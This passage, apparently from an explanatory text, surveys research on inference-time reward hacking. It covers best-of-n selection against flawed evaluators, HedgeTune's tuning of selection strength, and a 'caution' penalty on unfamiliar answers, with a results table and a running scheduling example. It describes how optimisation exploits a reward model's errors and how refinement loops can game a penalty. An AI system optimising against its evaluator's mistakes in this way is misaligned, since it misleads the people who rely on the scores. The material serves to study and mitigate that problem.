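Wachi and colleagues tested a similar limit on answers that had passed their safety filter. The limit kept the share of unsafe answers among those picked closer to the share among all answers that passed. This helped when Beaver scored the answers, but with Skywork the limited method picked unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for taking the highest score. Skywork tended to give safe answers higher scores, and the limit kept the search from taking full advantage of that.

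Another approach is to find the point where more selection starts to lower true quality. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that for best-of-*n* and some related methods, true quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. If it rises and then falls, there is a single best setting. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, calculates that setting from a sample of answers with both evaluator scores and true scores. In one test, the evaluator ranked the top 5% of answers in reverse but was right about the rest. With about 50 candidates or more, a tuned method that sometimes picks lower-scored answers achieved about 10% higher true quality than best-of-*n*.

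Someone has to provide the true scores for this calibration, although a slower and better judge may be good enough. The proof also doesn't apply to refinement loops, where quality can change direction more than once. A loop may damage a plan for a hundred rounds and then find a real improvement, or the reverse, so a number of rounds that is safe for one plan may be wrong for the next.

Block also worked on a method, *caution*, that does try to tell errors from good answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) argues that limits like Huang's are too conservative because they hold back every unusual answer, including good ones. Caution trains a small network to predict how the reward model internally represents ordinary answers. The network predicts poorly when an answer is unfamiliar, and the method subtracts that prediction error from the answer's score.

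They trained the network on school mathematics and tested it there and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Test | Method of choosing | Highest accuracy at any number of answers | Accuracy with 512 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| School mathematics | Reward model with caution | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Reward model | 17.3% | 1.7% |
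| BIG-Bench Hard | Reward model with caution | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Caution alone | 22.9% | 22.1% |

On both tests, caution raised peak accuracy and reduced the later decline, so it blocked errors more than it blocked good answers. In one problem about laundry, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, detailed and wrong. Caution moved that answer down to 996th place, probably in part because the answer didn't follow the required format. On BIG-Bench Hard, the reward model's scores were so misleading that ignoring them and choosing the most familiar answer worked better.

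A caution penalty works only if errors look stranger than good answers. A week with one extra chapel looks ordinary. If a week has enough chapels to look strange, an equally unusual but wonderful week would look strange too. Yu and colleagues tested at most 512 independent answers, chosen in a single round. If Ana subtracted the penalty from Rita's marks in every round, it would become part of the evaluator, and the loop could exploit the penalty's mistakes as well as Rita's. It would be safer to apply the penalty once, to the finished week, and throw the week away if it fails.
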